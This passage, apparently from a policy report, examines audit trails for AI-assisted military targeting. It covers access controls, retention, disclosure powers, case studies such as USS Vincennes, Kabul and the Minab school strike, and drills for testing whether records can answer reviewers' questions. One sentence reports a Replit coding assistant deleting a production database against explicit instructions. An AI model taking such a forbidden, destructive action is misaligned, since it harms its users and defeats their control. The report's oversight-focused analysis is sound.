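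Records also become more sensitive when they are combined. One fuel request reveals little, but a month of requests, with times and roads, could reveal how much fuel a base uses and when the next convoy is likely to leave. Security specialists call this the mosaic effect. A collection may therefore need a higher classification than any single entry in it.

Leaked logs can also put people in danger. They could expose analysts and legal officers to threats by naming them. The records may contain the faces, home addresses and phone calls of civilians, including people the force investigated and cleared. If their names leaked, neighbours might still treat them as suspects or informants.

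### Extracts and controls on reviewers

Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving different readers different views of a record, all linked to the same action identifier and source. For the 02:47 strike, these might be:

- for the supplier's engineer, the model version, the confidence score and the input, without names or coordinates
- for the partner country, the entries that used its data and the conditions on which it shared them
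- for a legislative committee's cleared staff, totals for all strikes and full records of a few that the committee chooses
- for an injured civilian, the fact of the strike, the responsible organisation, the authority it claimed and a way to challenge its account

Role-based access ties permission to read records to a person's job, so a legal officer who moves to another post loses access. A need-to-know rule narrows access further. For instance, a lawyer reviewing the 02:47 strike would have no reason to open the record of a strike the week before.

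Whoever redacts an extract can remove embarrassing facts along with secret ones. In the 02:47 record, for example, they could black out the line about the outdated legal review. The unit under review should therefore not make the redactions alone. Each redaction should leave a visible gap with a stated reason, and a fully cleared reviewer should compare the extract with the original.

Reviewers can misuse their access too. An officer might look up a neighbour, or a commander under investigation might try to find out who has given evidence. The system should log every search, view and export, along with the number of the case that justified it, and send this log to an office that the reviewers do not control. NIST's catalogue also has optional controls for making access to audit records read-only and for requiring two people to approve their deletion.

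### Retention periods and legal holds

NIST lets each organisation set its own retention period. The right period depends on how long after an event serious questions could arise. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, and witnesses may come forward only after a conflict ends. A force should keep records of strikes and detentions for decades, preferably in an offline archive. It can delete routine office conversations much sooner if records law allows.

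Different holders also need to keep their records for matching periods. Suppose a unit keeps strike records for 25 years, the integrator keeps configurations for one year, and the cloud host keeps access logs for 90 days. If a complaint arrives after four months, the host's logs will be gone. After thirteen months, the integrator's configurations will be gone too, and the unit's remaining records may not show which threshold the software used. Contracts should set a common minimum retention period for everything a reviewer would need.

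A legal hold is an order to stop routine deletion of records that an investigation or lawsuit may need. After a strike, the force should send one to every organisation in its index. The hold should cover the software version and thresholds as well as the decision record, and each organisation should confirm what it has preserved.

Records can be lost if a hold is delayed. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200, the Israeli unit in the Azure case, appears to have moved its store of intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of the original article. Whatever the reason for the move, a host cannot preserve files that a customer has already removed. A credible report of civilian harm should therefore trigger a hold automatically, before anyone publicises the case.

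A hold must also go to an organisation that has the data. Anthropic reported seven government preservation requests covering 29 accounts in the second half of 2025. It also received two legal demands for content, a category that includes users' prompts, and provided data in both cases. For Claude on a classified network, the company could preserve the model and its test results but would have no prompts to hand over.

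### Who can compel disclosure

Commanders can order a unit to surrender its records, but they may share responsibility for the decision under review. US inspectors general have a legal right to their department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors, including cloud hosts and integrators. However, the defense secretary can stop an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must then receive an explanation. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, as President Trump removed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

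A national investigator usually cannot compel an ally to hand over its records. Australian investigators could obtain their own legal officer's advice on the 02:47 strike, but would have to ask the partner for the records of its sixteen hours of observation.

Courts can order disclosure, and in the Anthropic case, which concerned procurement, the government filed its entire administrative record on the public docket. In a lawsuit over a strike, however, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security, and the case might fail without that evidence. In federal criminal trials, a judge can sometimes approve an unclassified summary in place of a classified document. A well-organised decision record would help the judge check that the summary was fair.

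Congress can subpoena records and restrict spending. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that, if enacted, would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released certain material, including the Minab investigation, two investigations into civilian harm in Yemen and unedited videos of strikes on boats. Apart from the videos, the committee asked for investigations rather than the underlying logs, so legislators would still depend largely on the department's choice of evidence.

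A committee can also ask a contractor for records that the Pentagon will not release, but an executive order of 20 November 2026 makes this harder. According to Crowell & Moring, federal contractors must immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that officials consider protected by executive privilege. The order covers subcontractors, so it could apply to a model supplier that works through an integrator. Congress could challenge an instruction in court, but a cloud host might delete its logs before the case ends.

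A force can send an encrypted copy of the record of each serious decision to an outside archive as soon as the record is complete, so that the unit cannot delay later disclosure by withholding or deleting its own copy. Cryptographers can split the archive's key into three parts so that any two will open it. If the inspector general, the department's senior lawyer and a judge each held one part, none of them could open the archive alone or stop the other two from opening it. They would still need legal authority to open it.

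## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Investigators have to combine entries from several organisations' records into one account of an incident. The order in which they work can affect that account. If they interview people before securing the logs, somebody may update the software in the meantime. Witnesses who see the logs before being interviewed may mistake what the logs contain for their own memories.

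### The procedure

For the fuel convoy that turned back at the closed bridge, an investigator would take six steps.

1. Preserve the records and the configuration. Copy the logs, the saved screens, the road table and the exact version of the route planner before anyone restarts it, and work only on the copies. Ask the officer and the engineers to write down separately what they remember before they see any of this material.
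2. Build one timeline. Convert all times to one clock, and give each entry its source and its possible error. Keep recorded events visibly separate from remembered ones.
3. Compare the data, the display and people's memories. The planner's road data was out of date and the warning was three menus away, so the officer may sincerely remember looking at a current map.
4. Find where the error entered. Start from the physical facts and follow them forward to the first wrong entry. For the convoy, the error entered between the engineers' log, which contained the closure, and the planner. The officer's acceptance was a later chance to catch it.
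5. Test other explanations. Rerun the planner with the closure added, and check how it ranked closed roads on earlier days, to see whether a working feed would have made a difference.
6. State what nobody can establish, and why. An entry may be unavailable because nobody made it, because somebody lost it or because its holder will not release it. Sometimes two entries conflict and nothing else can decide between them.

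Who can fix a gap in the records depends on its cause. Designers can add a field that the system did not record, and better storage can prevent records from being lost, but only a court, a legislature or the holder can disclose a secret record.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning how something turned out, to think it was easier to predict than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Telling investigators to ignore the outcome is therefore a weak safeguard.

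Hindsight bias makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Suppose the planner had displayed "road data may be old" on the officer's main screen before a convoy failed. Afterwards, that warning would look damning. But if it had appeared on 180 of the last 200 routes, and 179 of those convoys had arrived safely, failure followed the warning only about 0.6 percent of the time. The officer would have had little reason to treat it as urgent, though the unit should explain why it tolerated a warning that was nearly always on. An investigator needs the records of decisions that ended well to make this calculation, and most inquiries never open them.

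Another safeguard is a blind review. The investigator removes the outcome from the convoy's record, mixes it with nine similar records and asks officers who have not heard of the incident what they would have done in each case. If most also choose the northern road, the decision was ordinary and the main fault probably lies elsewhere. For a famous incident, the investigator would have to change names and places, and officers may still recognise it.

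When a blind review is impossible, reviewers can read the record in the order in which the decision-makers received the information, and write down their judgement at each stage before reading further. The reasonable-commander test requires much the same approach. Reviewers can still use their knowledge of the outcome to decide where to look.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and weapons, recorded the flight on magnetic tape.

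The official inquiry, which Fogarty (1988) describes in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, followed most of the procedure above. A courier took the tapes to a naval laboratory in Virginia on 5 July. The laboratory signed for them the next day and copied them before extracting the data. Investigators then combined the data with testimony and logs from three ships into one timeline covering about seven minutes. They underlined every event that came from the tapes, so readers can tell recorded events from those a sailor remembered.

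The tapes and the crew disagreed on the points that mattered most.

| Time (GMT) | Aegis data | What members of the crew reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | The aircraft's transponder (a radio that answers queries with a code) sends only Mode III, which airliners use | A Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| 06:52 | Climbing through about 10,000 feet, 20 nautical miles away | Descending between 25 and 20 miles |
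| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet at 15 miles, climbing | One operator remembered 11,000 feet, another 7,700 |
| 06:54, missile launch | 12,950 feet, climbing, 385 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The data let investigators trace the false F-14 code to a probable source. An operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that read transponder codes kept querying the area around the airport instead of following the airliner, and a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that morning could have carried the signal to the ship. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent it.

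Fogarty concluded that the figure of 7,800 feet was a real reading that one supervisor remembered from the wrong moment. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea. Without the tapes, several sailors' agreement that the aircraft was descending might have seemed strong evidence. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review that it was unclear whether they had reached that belief independently.

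It is harder to explain why a petty officer reported a descent before the launch, when his own console should have shown a climb. Fogarty suggested that he might have called out only the shrinking distance, which others heard as altitude, or confused the two numbers on his display. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone already convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new data to fit it.

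The US Navy's official history, *The Fog of War*, gives another explanation. Vincennes first tracked the airliner under the number 4474. The system then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131, and 4474 went to a distant US Navy jet. When the captain, Will Rogers, asked about 4474, he was correctly told that it was descending at 450 knots, but the number now referred to the jet.

Fogarty's timeline partly supports this account. At 06:52 an operator briefly selected track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed that the crew later reported for the airliner. But the number left the ship's system 40 seconds later, so the account depends on exactly when Rogers asked. Fogarty ruled out a different fault, in which two aircraft shared the number 4131 at the same time, but that finding does not exclude the possibility that Rogers asked about an old number.

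Investigators lacked two records that could have shown which of these explanations was right. They could not extract data from the Aegis display system, so they could not determine what Rogers and his two main advisers had done at their consoles. They also relied on witnesses' memories for much of what people said over the ship's internal circuits. An audio recording would have preserved the track number Rogers used and the words of the reply.

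The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about what it meant. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that one piece of information would have settled the matter, given the approaching aircraft, the unanswered warnings and the gun battle. Reviewers could use the tapes to prove that the report was false, but not to determine how much weight Rogers gave it.

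Fogarty's report limits hindsight by presenting the intelligence warnings, the rules of engagement and the gun battle before the air engagement, so readers learn the facts in roughly the order the crew did. Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. He also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Both judgments can be correct, because Rogers had less than four minutes to decide and trusted his staff to report what their consoles showed.

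Kahn and colleagues' description of a crew that rejected a correct identification therefore needs qualifying. Aegis recorded the altitude and the code correctly, but Crowe pointed out that it was not designed to identify types of aircraft. An officer on Vincennes did call out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain of another ship, USS Sides, judged it to be an airliner. According to the US Navy history, he did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

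The inquiry also corrected the Pentagon's first public account, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the normal air corridor, but the investigation found that it was flying more slowly and climbing inside the corridor. The people who gave the first account believed it, so an inquiry should not end early just because an account is sincere.

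### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Military staff had followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing an Islamic State attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. The Pentagon defended the strike at first and admitted the mistake on 17 September.

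Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, had the drone video and interviews with people involved in the strike. He reported in November 2021 that they had broken no law. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new evidence as support for an existing belief. Once staff suspected Ahmadi, his ordinary stops around the city looked to them like preparations for an attack.

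Said also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child was far from obvious at the time and that a viewer had to be looking for one. His own team was looking, because they already knew that children had died. Reviewers could test how easy the child was to miss by showing the footage at normal speed, mixed with footage of empty courtyards, to analysts who do not know the case. If nearly all of them missed the child, the strike team's failure would be understandable, and the force would need a better way to search for civilians before a strike.

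It is unclear whether anyone involved saw the child in time to stop the launch. To find out, a reviewer would need an entry for those two minutes showing who was watching that part of the picture, what they reported and when the strike team heard it. The full report is classified, so such an entry may exist without being public. Said also recommended steps against confirmation bias, such as giving someone the job of challenging the team's assumptions. If a force records those challenges and the answers, later reviewers can see when the team last considered an innocent explanation.

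Said did not blame AI in his public findings. People made this mistake while watching hours of live video, so an investigator who finds the same pattern in an AI-assisted strike should not assume that the software caused it.

### Strikes with an unrecorded or secret AI role

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, American aircraft attacked a vehicle carrying three farm labourers home from work. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm.

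*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* revealed AI's role in the attack this year. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the strike. The US military had already rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, but never released the results. For more than six years, the public had no way of knowing that they should ask about AI.

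The detection seems to have been correct, because there was a vehicle on the road. If the men were civilians, the error came later, when somebody decided the vehicle was hostile. Perhaps the software marked it only as a vehicle and an analyst judged it a threat, or perhaps the commander assumed anyone driving near the raid at night was an enemy. The records lack the alert and the words staff used to pass it to the commander. The Pentagon may still hold both. But if the earlier reviewers did not know that Maven was involved, they had no reason to request its output, and the system may since have deleted it.

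A later case suggests that the military sometimes cannot tell whether AI was involved in a strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said machine learning had helped identify targets. The military later accepted that one of the strikes had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

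Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, asked whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death. A military spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. A spokesperson relying on a file with no field for the use of AI would give both answers. If nobody would have recorded the use of AI, the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that it was not used.

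Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used in choosing targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven, already puts a standard notice on AI-generated intelligence products. If targeting staff copied that notice into each strike's file, an assessor could see at once whether to request the model's output.

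### The Minab school, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war and identifies the missile as American. Reported deaths range from about 150 to 175, at least 120 of them children.

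The Pentagon's investigation began in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the attack and that the military delayed a related intelligence review. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had not published them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It appears not to have done so by early December either.

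Accounts of the cause therefore come from the press. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the unreleased review. The officials named four contributing factors: flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline names only AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). The public cannot check either account, and even Anthropic's chief executive did not know in June whether Claude had played a part.

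The staffing cuts are an important alternative explanation. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, report that in 2025 the defense secretary cut the programme for reducing civilian harm, although the top commanders he polled wanted to keep it. Someone in that programme might have noticed the school whether or not the target came from software. By August 2026 the department was considering partially restoring the programme.

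The reported factors may also have combined. An old image would do no harm if an analyst compared it with a new one, which an analyst with enough time might have done. Investigators can separate the possibilities by checking the records for the traces each would have left.

| Possible explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| An old entry in a target database, with no significant role for AI | A human nomination of the building, and no AI output that changed its priority |
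| AI ranked or recommended the building from old data | The recommendation, with the date of the image the software used |
| The system or a person gave a warning that others ignored | The warning, the time, and the names of those who received it |
| Nobody had time to check | Many approvals close together, and source images that nobody opened |

More than one row could be true. The most useful entry would be the last verification of the building before the strike, showing who or what checked it, when, and against which image. Over-reliance on AI would be a strong explanation if the only check was an automated one against an image from before the building became a school, but a poor one if an analyst had examined a recent image and still approved the target. The Pentagon's investigators may have this entry, but it is not public.

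### The congressional hearing on speed

Minab was also part of the background to a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

Official claims about speed explain the concern. Airwars quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, as saying Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He also said a targeting team of 20 people using Maven and Palantir's software had outperformed the 2,000-person cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people had to review 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would review 50, or one every 72 seconds.

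That calculation shows the witnesses' warning is plausible, but a maximum rate leaves out any earlier work on a target, as does the 20-second figure in the Lavender dispute. Many of the 1,000 decisions may also be dismissals that need little attention. To test the warning, Congress would need the total human review time for each approved target. It could then check whether targets with shorter reviews had more errors.

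### The Airwars study of Somalia

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less dangerous for civilians in general. Shabibi tried to answer that question by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven arrived at an airbase there that US special forces used. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures.

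| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The deaths per strike in the last row are calculated from the first two rows. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 come from more deaths per strike.

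The change in the share of harmful strikes is less certain than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A few very deadly strikes could also change the average number of deaths considerably.

Several other things changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths even without AI. Some took effect before December, so the "before" period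 also includes strikes under the looser rules.

In 2018, a US drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and her young daughter. The Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged the deaths but found that the force had followed standard procedures, according to a Pulitzer Center (2023) article. The strike happened after Maven was introduced, but to attribute the deaths to Maven, an investigator would need to know whether anyone had used it for that strike and whether the procedures would have allowed the attack anyway.

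The Pentagon keeps the number of AI-assisted strikes classified. Suppose analysts used Maven for 50 of the 153 later strikes, a number invented for this example, and 31 of the 153 harmed civilians. Those totals would be consistent with analysts having used Maven for none of the 31 harmful strikes, all of them, or any number in between.

| Effect of Maven | Harmful strikes among the 50 with Maven | Harmful strikes among the 103 without |
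|---|---|---|
| None | 10 (20%) | 21 (20%) |
| Apparently more dangerous | 25 (50%) | 6 (6%) |
| Apparently safer | 2 (4%) | 29 (28%) |

A complete list would not be enough to settle the matter. If commanders used Maven mainly in towns, where civilians are harder to avoid, AI-assisted strikes would look worse for that reason alone. A fair comparison would match strikes by place, type of target and rules in force. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven arrived later.

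The counts depend on which strikes researchers include. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives an estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. The new study's minimum is higher, at 104, even though it covers only four years. The study counts alleged strikes, which may be a broader category, but outsiders would need the strike-by-strike list to confirm that this explains the difference.

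The joint version of the study in The Intercept is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. This is accurate, but readers may infer that AI caused the rise. Shabibi concludes more carefully that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The public data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm either. Palantir told Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, which also can't be confirmed from these data.

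For each strike, researchers need to know whether AI helped to find, select or rank the target, and which rules applied. The Pentagon could release both facts without coordinates or the names of targets, although an enemy might learn something from patterns in AI use. It is now publishing less. US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year but stopped sharing estimates of casualties and civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia as Trump Continues Record-Breaking Bombing Campaign*. Anyone who repeats the Airwars comparison for the current campaign will have to rely even more on local reports.

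## Testing an audit trail before it is needed

The US military told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped select the strike that killed a student. A force can find such a gap in its records before anyone dies by having people try to answer a reviewer's questions from the records of an ordinary decision.

Testing an audit trail requires more than checking that the logs exist. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) uses the term "container fallacy" for the assumption that an organisation with logs must also have the answers reviewers need. In July 2025, for example, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to. Public reports establish the deletion, but not the policy or authorisation behind it.

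*Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026) measured how much of seven kinds of evidence a reader could recover from example traces for six commercial agent platforms. Scores ranged from 42.9 to 85.7 percent, with partial evidence counting as half. All six traces contained the agent's action, but none contained the model's reasoning in a form an outsider could inspect. The traces were hand-made examples, one for each platform, so a force would have to test its own system.

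### The reconstruction drill

In a reconstruction drill, reviewers who were absent when a decision was made must answer a fixed list of questions about it within a set time, using only the records. For the fuel convoy's unit, an organiser could pick one of last month's route decisions at random and give its records to two pairs of reviewers from another base, each made up of a lawyer and a logistics officer. The pairs would work separately for four hours, without calling the officer who made the decision or the engineers who maintain the planner. The organiser would interview those people beforehand to prepare an answer key. If the decision was made during an exercise, an observer's notes would make a better key.

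The questions might be:

1. What did the officer ask the planner, and when?
2. Which data did the planner use, and how old was it?
3. Which version and settings were in force?
4. What did the screen show, including warnings?
5. Which routes did the planner rank lower?
6. Who accepted the route, on what authority and for what reason?
7. What else could the officer have found out in time?
8. Which relevant records are missing, and who should hold them?

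Lawyers and investigators should write the list of questions, because the people who built the log will tend to ask about the fields they included. *Brain API* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, includes a small test of this kind. Its full decision record contained the answers to all six of an auditor's questions, while an ordinary log, which held one proposal and one verdict, contained the answers to two. The ordinary log did not show which alternatives existed, and an auditor could not use it to check how the system had chosen. The same team designed the record and wrote the questions, so the perfect score is unsurprising.

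At least one drill a year should use a decision from eleven months earlier. If a cloud host deletes its access logs after 90 days, a drill on last week's decision will not reveal that older logs are missing.

Another drill should withhold one organisation's records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a card of questions to ask about any agent system, including what happens when logs are missing, redacted or detached. The organiser could remove the ally's entries and see which of the eight questions the reviewers can still answer. The drill would also test the claim in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that linked identifiers let an auditor tell exactly which records are missing.

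A drill can also include a replay. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, proposes that auditors replay a sample of decisions and report how often the results match. When a result differs, they should be able to explain the difference from the records, without relying on the agent's own account. This standard is fair for language models because they often give different answers to the same request.

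### Scoring a drill

A wrong answer is worse than no answer, because an investigator may blame the wrong person. The scoring should therefore penalise it.

| Reviewers' answer | Points | What the unit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the entries that support it | 2 | Nothing |
| Partly correct or partly supported | 1 | Find the missing field or link |
| "The records cannot answer this", correctly | 0 | Record a defect in the logging |
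| Wrong | −2 | Find out which entry misled the reviewers |

Eight questions give a maximum of 16 points. A pair with five supported answers, one partial answer and one wrong answer, who also correctly said that the remaining question could not be answered from the records, would score 9 points, or 56 percent.

A high total score can hide a serious failure. If reviewers of a strike answer seven questions perfectly but cannot establish who authorised it, they score 14 out of 16, yet the trail is inadequate. The force should choose a few essential questions in advance and fail the trail if reviewers miss any of them. It should also compare the two pairs' answers, because if careful reviewers disagree, the record is probably ambiguous.

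*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating each unanswered question as a fault in the logging and improving the record format to correct it. This also keeps the drill from becoming an assessment of the officer who made the decision.

### Matching records against an independent count

A drill tests only recorded decisions. To find unrecorded ones, the force needs a count of actions from a source that the AI system does not control, such as mission logs, ammunition returns or a mail gateway. If mission logs list 1,000 actions and 962 have decision records, the other 38, or 3.8 percent, have none.

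Staff should match each action to its own record rather than compare totals, because duplicate records can hide missing ones. If there are 1,000 actions and 1,000 records, but 38 of the records are duplicates, 38 actions could have no record. Staff should also match records back to actions, because a decision record with no corresponding action may reveal a gap in the mission log. Recommendations that people rejected led to no action, so staff can't check those against mission logs, but they can use the model server's count of requests.

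The Pentagon's inspector general used this kind of matching in an audit of Advana, a platform that collects data from 437 of the department's systems and offers AI tools for analysing it. DoD OIG's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) compared a list of connected systems with the agreements on file and found that 78 of the 387 non-financial systems had connected without an agreement. The list came from the office under audit, so the auditors would have missed any system absent from both the list and the files.

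The missing 3.8 percent may be very different from the rest. In this invented breakdown, most of the gaps occurred while the enemy was jamming the network.

| Network | Actions | With decision records | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 900 | 892 | 8 (0.9%) |
| Jammed | 100 | 70 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 962 | 38 (3.8%) |

Jamming often accompanies fighting, so the decisions most likely to need investigation would also be the most likely to lack a record. Gaps may also cluster around software crashes, rushed shifts or a person who deletes entries. Staff should break down the missing records by time, place, unit, system and type of action before deciding whether 3.8 percent is tolerable.

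### What a capture rate and a clean sample establish

A decision record depends on several links, and each can fail. If a record has five links and the system captures each one 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 90 percent of records (0.98<sup>5</sup>) will have all five, even though each component's figures look good. For 99 percent of records to be complete, the system would have to capture each link about 99.8 percent of the time.

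This calculation assumes that the links fail independently. In practice, one power cut may break all five at once. The share of complete records would be 98 percent if the failures always coincided and 90 percent if they never did. The independent estimate is therefore close to the worst case for the total, but it doesn't show which records would be incomplete.

Checking a random sample can put an upper limit on the share of records with gaps. If 1 percent of records had gaps, the chance of finding none in 300 random records would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9 percent. A force that checks 300 random records and finds no gaps can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the share is below about 1 percent. Finding one record with a gap would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent.

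The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every decision had the same chance of selection. Staff should draw the sample from the independent count, because a sample from the archive cannot include decisions with no record at all.
- Gaps occur independently. If one outage damaged 40 records in a row, the sample contains less information than its size suggests.
- The checkers notice every gap. If they notice only 80 percent, the limit rises to about 1.2 percent.
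- The system has not changed since the sampled period.

The limit also applies only to the whole group. If 15 of the 300 decisions were strikes, the same calculation shows only that the gap rate for strikes is below about 18 percent. A force that cares most about strikes should sample them separately.

### Deliberate faults

In an exercise, engineers can break parts of the system on purpose and check whether the audit trail shows the faults. They should do this on an exercise network, for the same reason that trainers keep planted recommendation errors out of live operations.

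| Fault | How to introduce it | Sign it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Cut link | Disconnect the convoy's tablet for 20 minutes | Entries for the start and end of the outage, then the delayed entries with event and arrival times and no missing numbers |
| Wrong clock | Set one workstation five minutes slow | An alert that its time differs from the others', and an entry with the size of the correction |
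| Changed model version | Install another version without telling the operators | The new version number in the next decision record, and an alert that nobody approved it |
| Full disk | Fill the log's storage with dummy data | A warning before it fills, an alert to named staff, then the response the force chose in advance |
| Missing partner data | Stop the ally's feed | A warning on the operator's screen, and the time of the last report in each record that relied on the feed |

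The engineers need a separate list of what they broke and when. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a way to produce this list automatically. Small programs sit between an agent and its tools, models, safety checks and other agents. When one of these programs triggers a fault, it writes the fault's type and location to a record that the investigators do not see.

Engineers also have to confirm that each deliberate fault took effect. *ClusterRCA* (2025), a study of faults in supercomputer networks, reports that some of its deliberate faults had no effect, for unknown reasons, and excludes those cases from its results. Without this check, a test of the trail could count a missing alert as a failure when nothing had gone wrong.

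Ordinary logs may perform badly in such tests. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) examined services that AI coding agents wrote. For the best model, the logs revealed only 13.99 percent of the injected faults, or 20.62 percent when counting only services that ran successfully. The services kept logs, but the entries rarely identified what had failed. Pentagon staff who build their own agents with AI could easily have the same problem.

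The wrong clock was especially hard to detect and appeared in the logs in only 7 of 555 cases. Users are unlikely to notice it either. In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems* (2026), clock errors of about 3 to 5 milliseconds began to put recorded events in an impossible order while the system kept working normally. The symptom sometimes later disappeared in longer runs, so testers should compare clocks throughout an exercise.

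A slow clock can also make a search miss evidence. If a workstation's clock is five minutes slow, it will stamp an event at 05:41 as 05:36. An investigator who requests everything from 05:40 onwards will not receive that record.

### Acceptance criteria

American forces have no joint standard for how much test evidence is enough to accept an AI system. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, notes that each service's testers set their own thresholds. The UK Ministry of Defence requires confidence in a system to match the reliance people place on it, but sets no figures for logging. A buyer therefore has to write the criteria into the contract. For a system that supports decisions to use force, reasonable starting points would be:

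- reviewers answer every essential question correctly in ten consecutive drills, and in drills with one holder's records withheld they correctly identify what is missing
- a random sample of 300 decisions contains no gaps
- each of the five faults produces its sign in every trial
- logging adds no more than half a second to any step that a person waits for
- a cleared reviewer from outside the unit obtains the complete record within one working day

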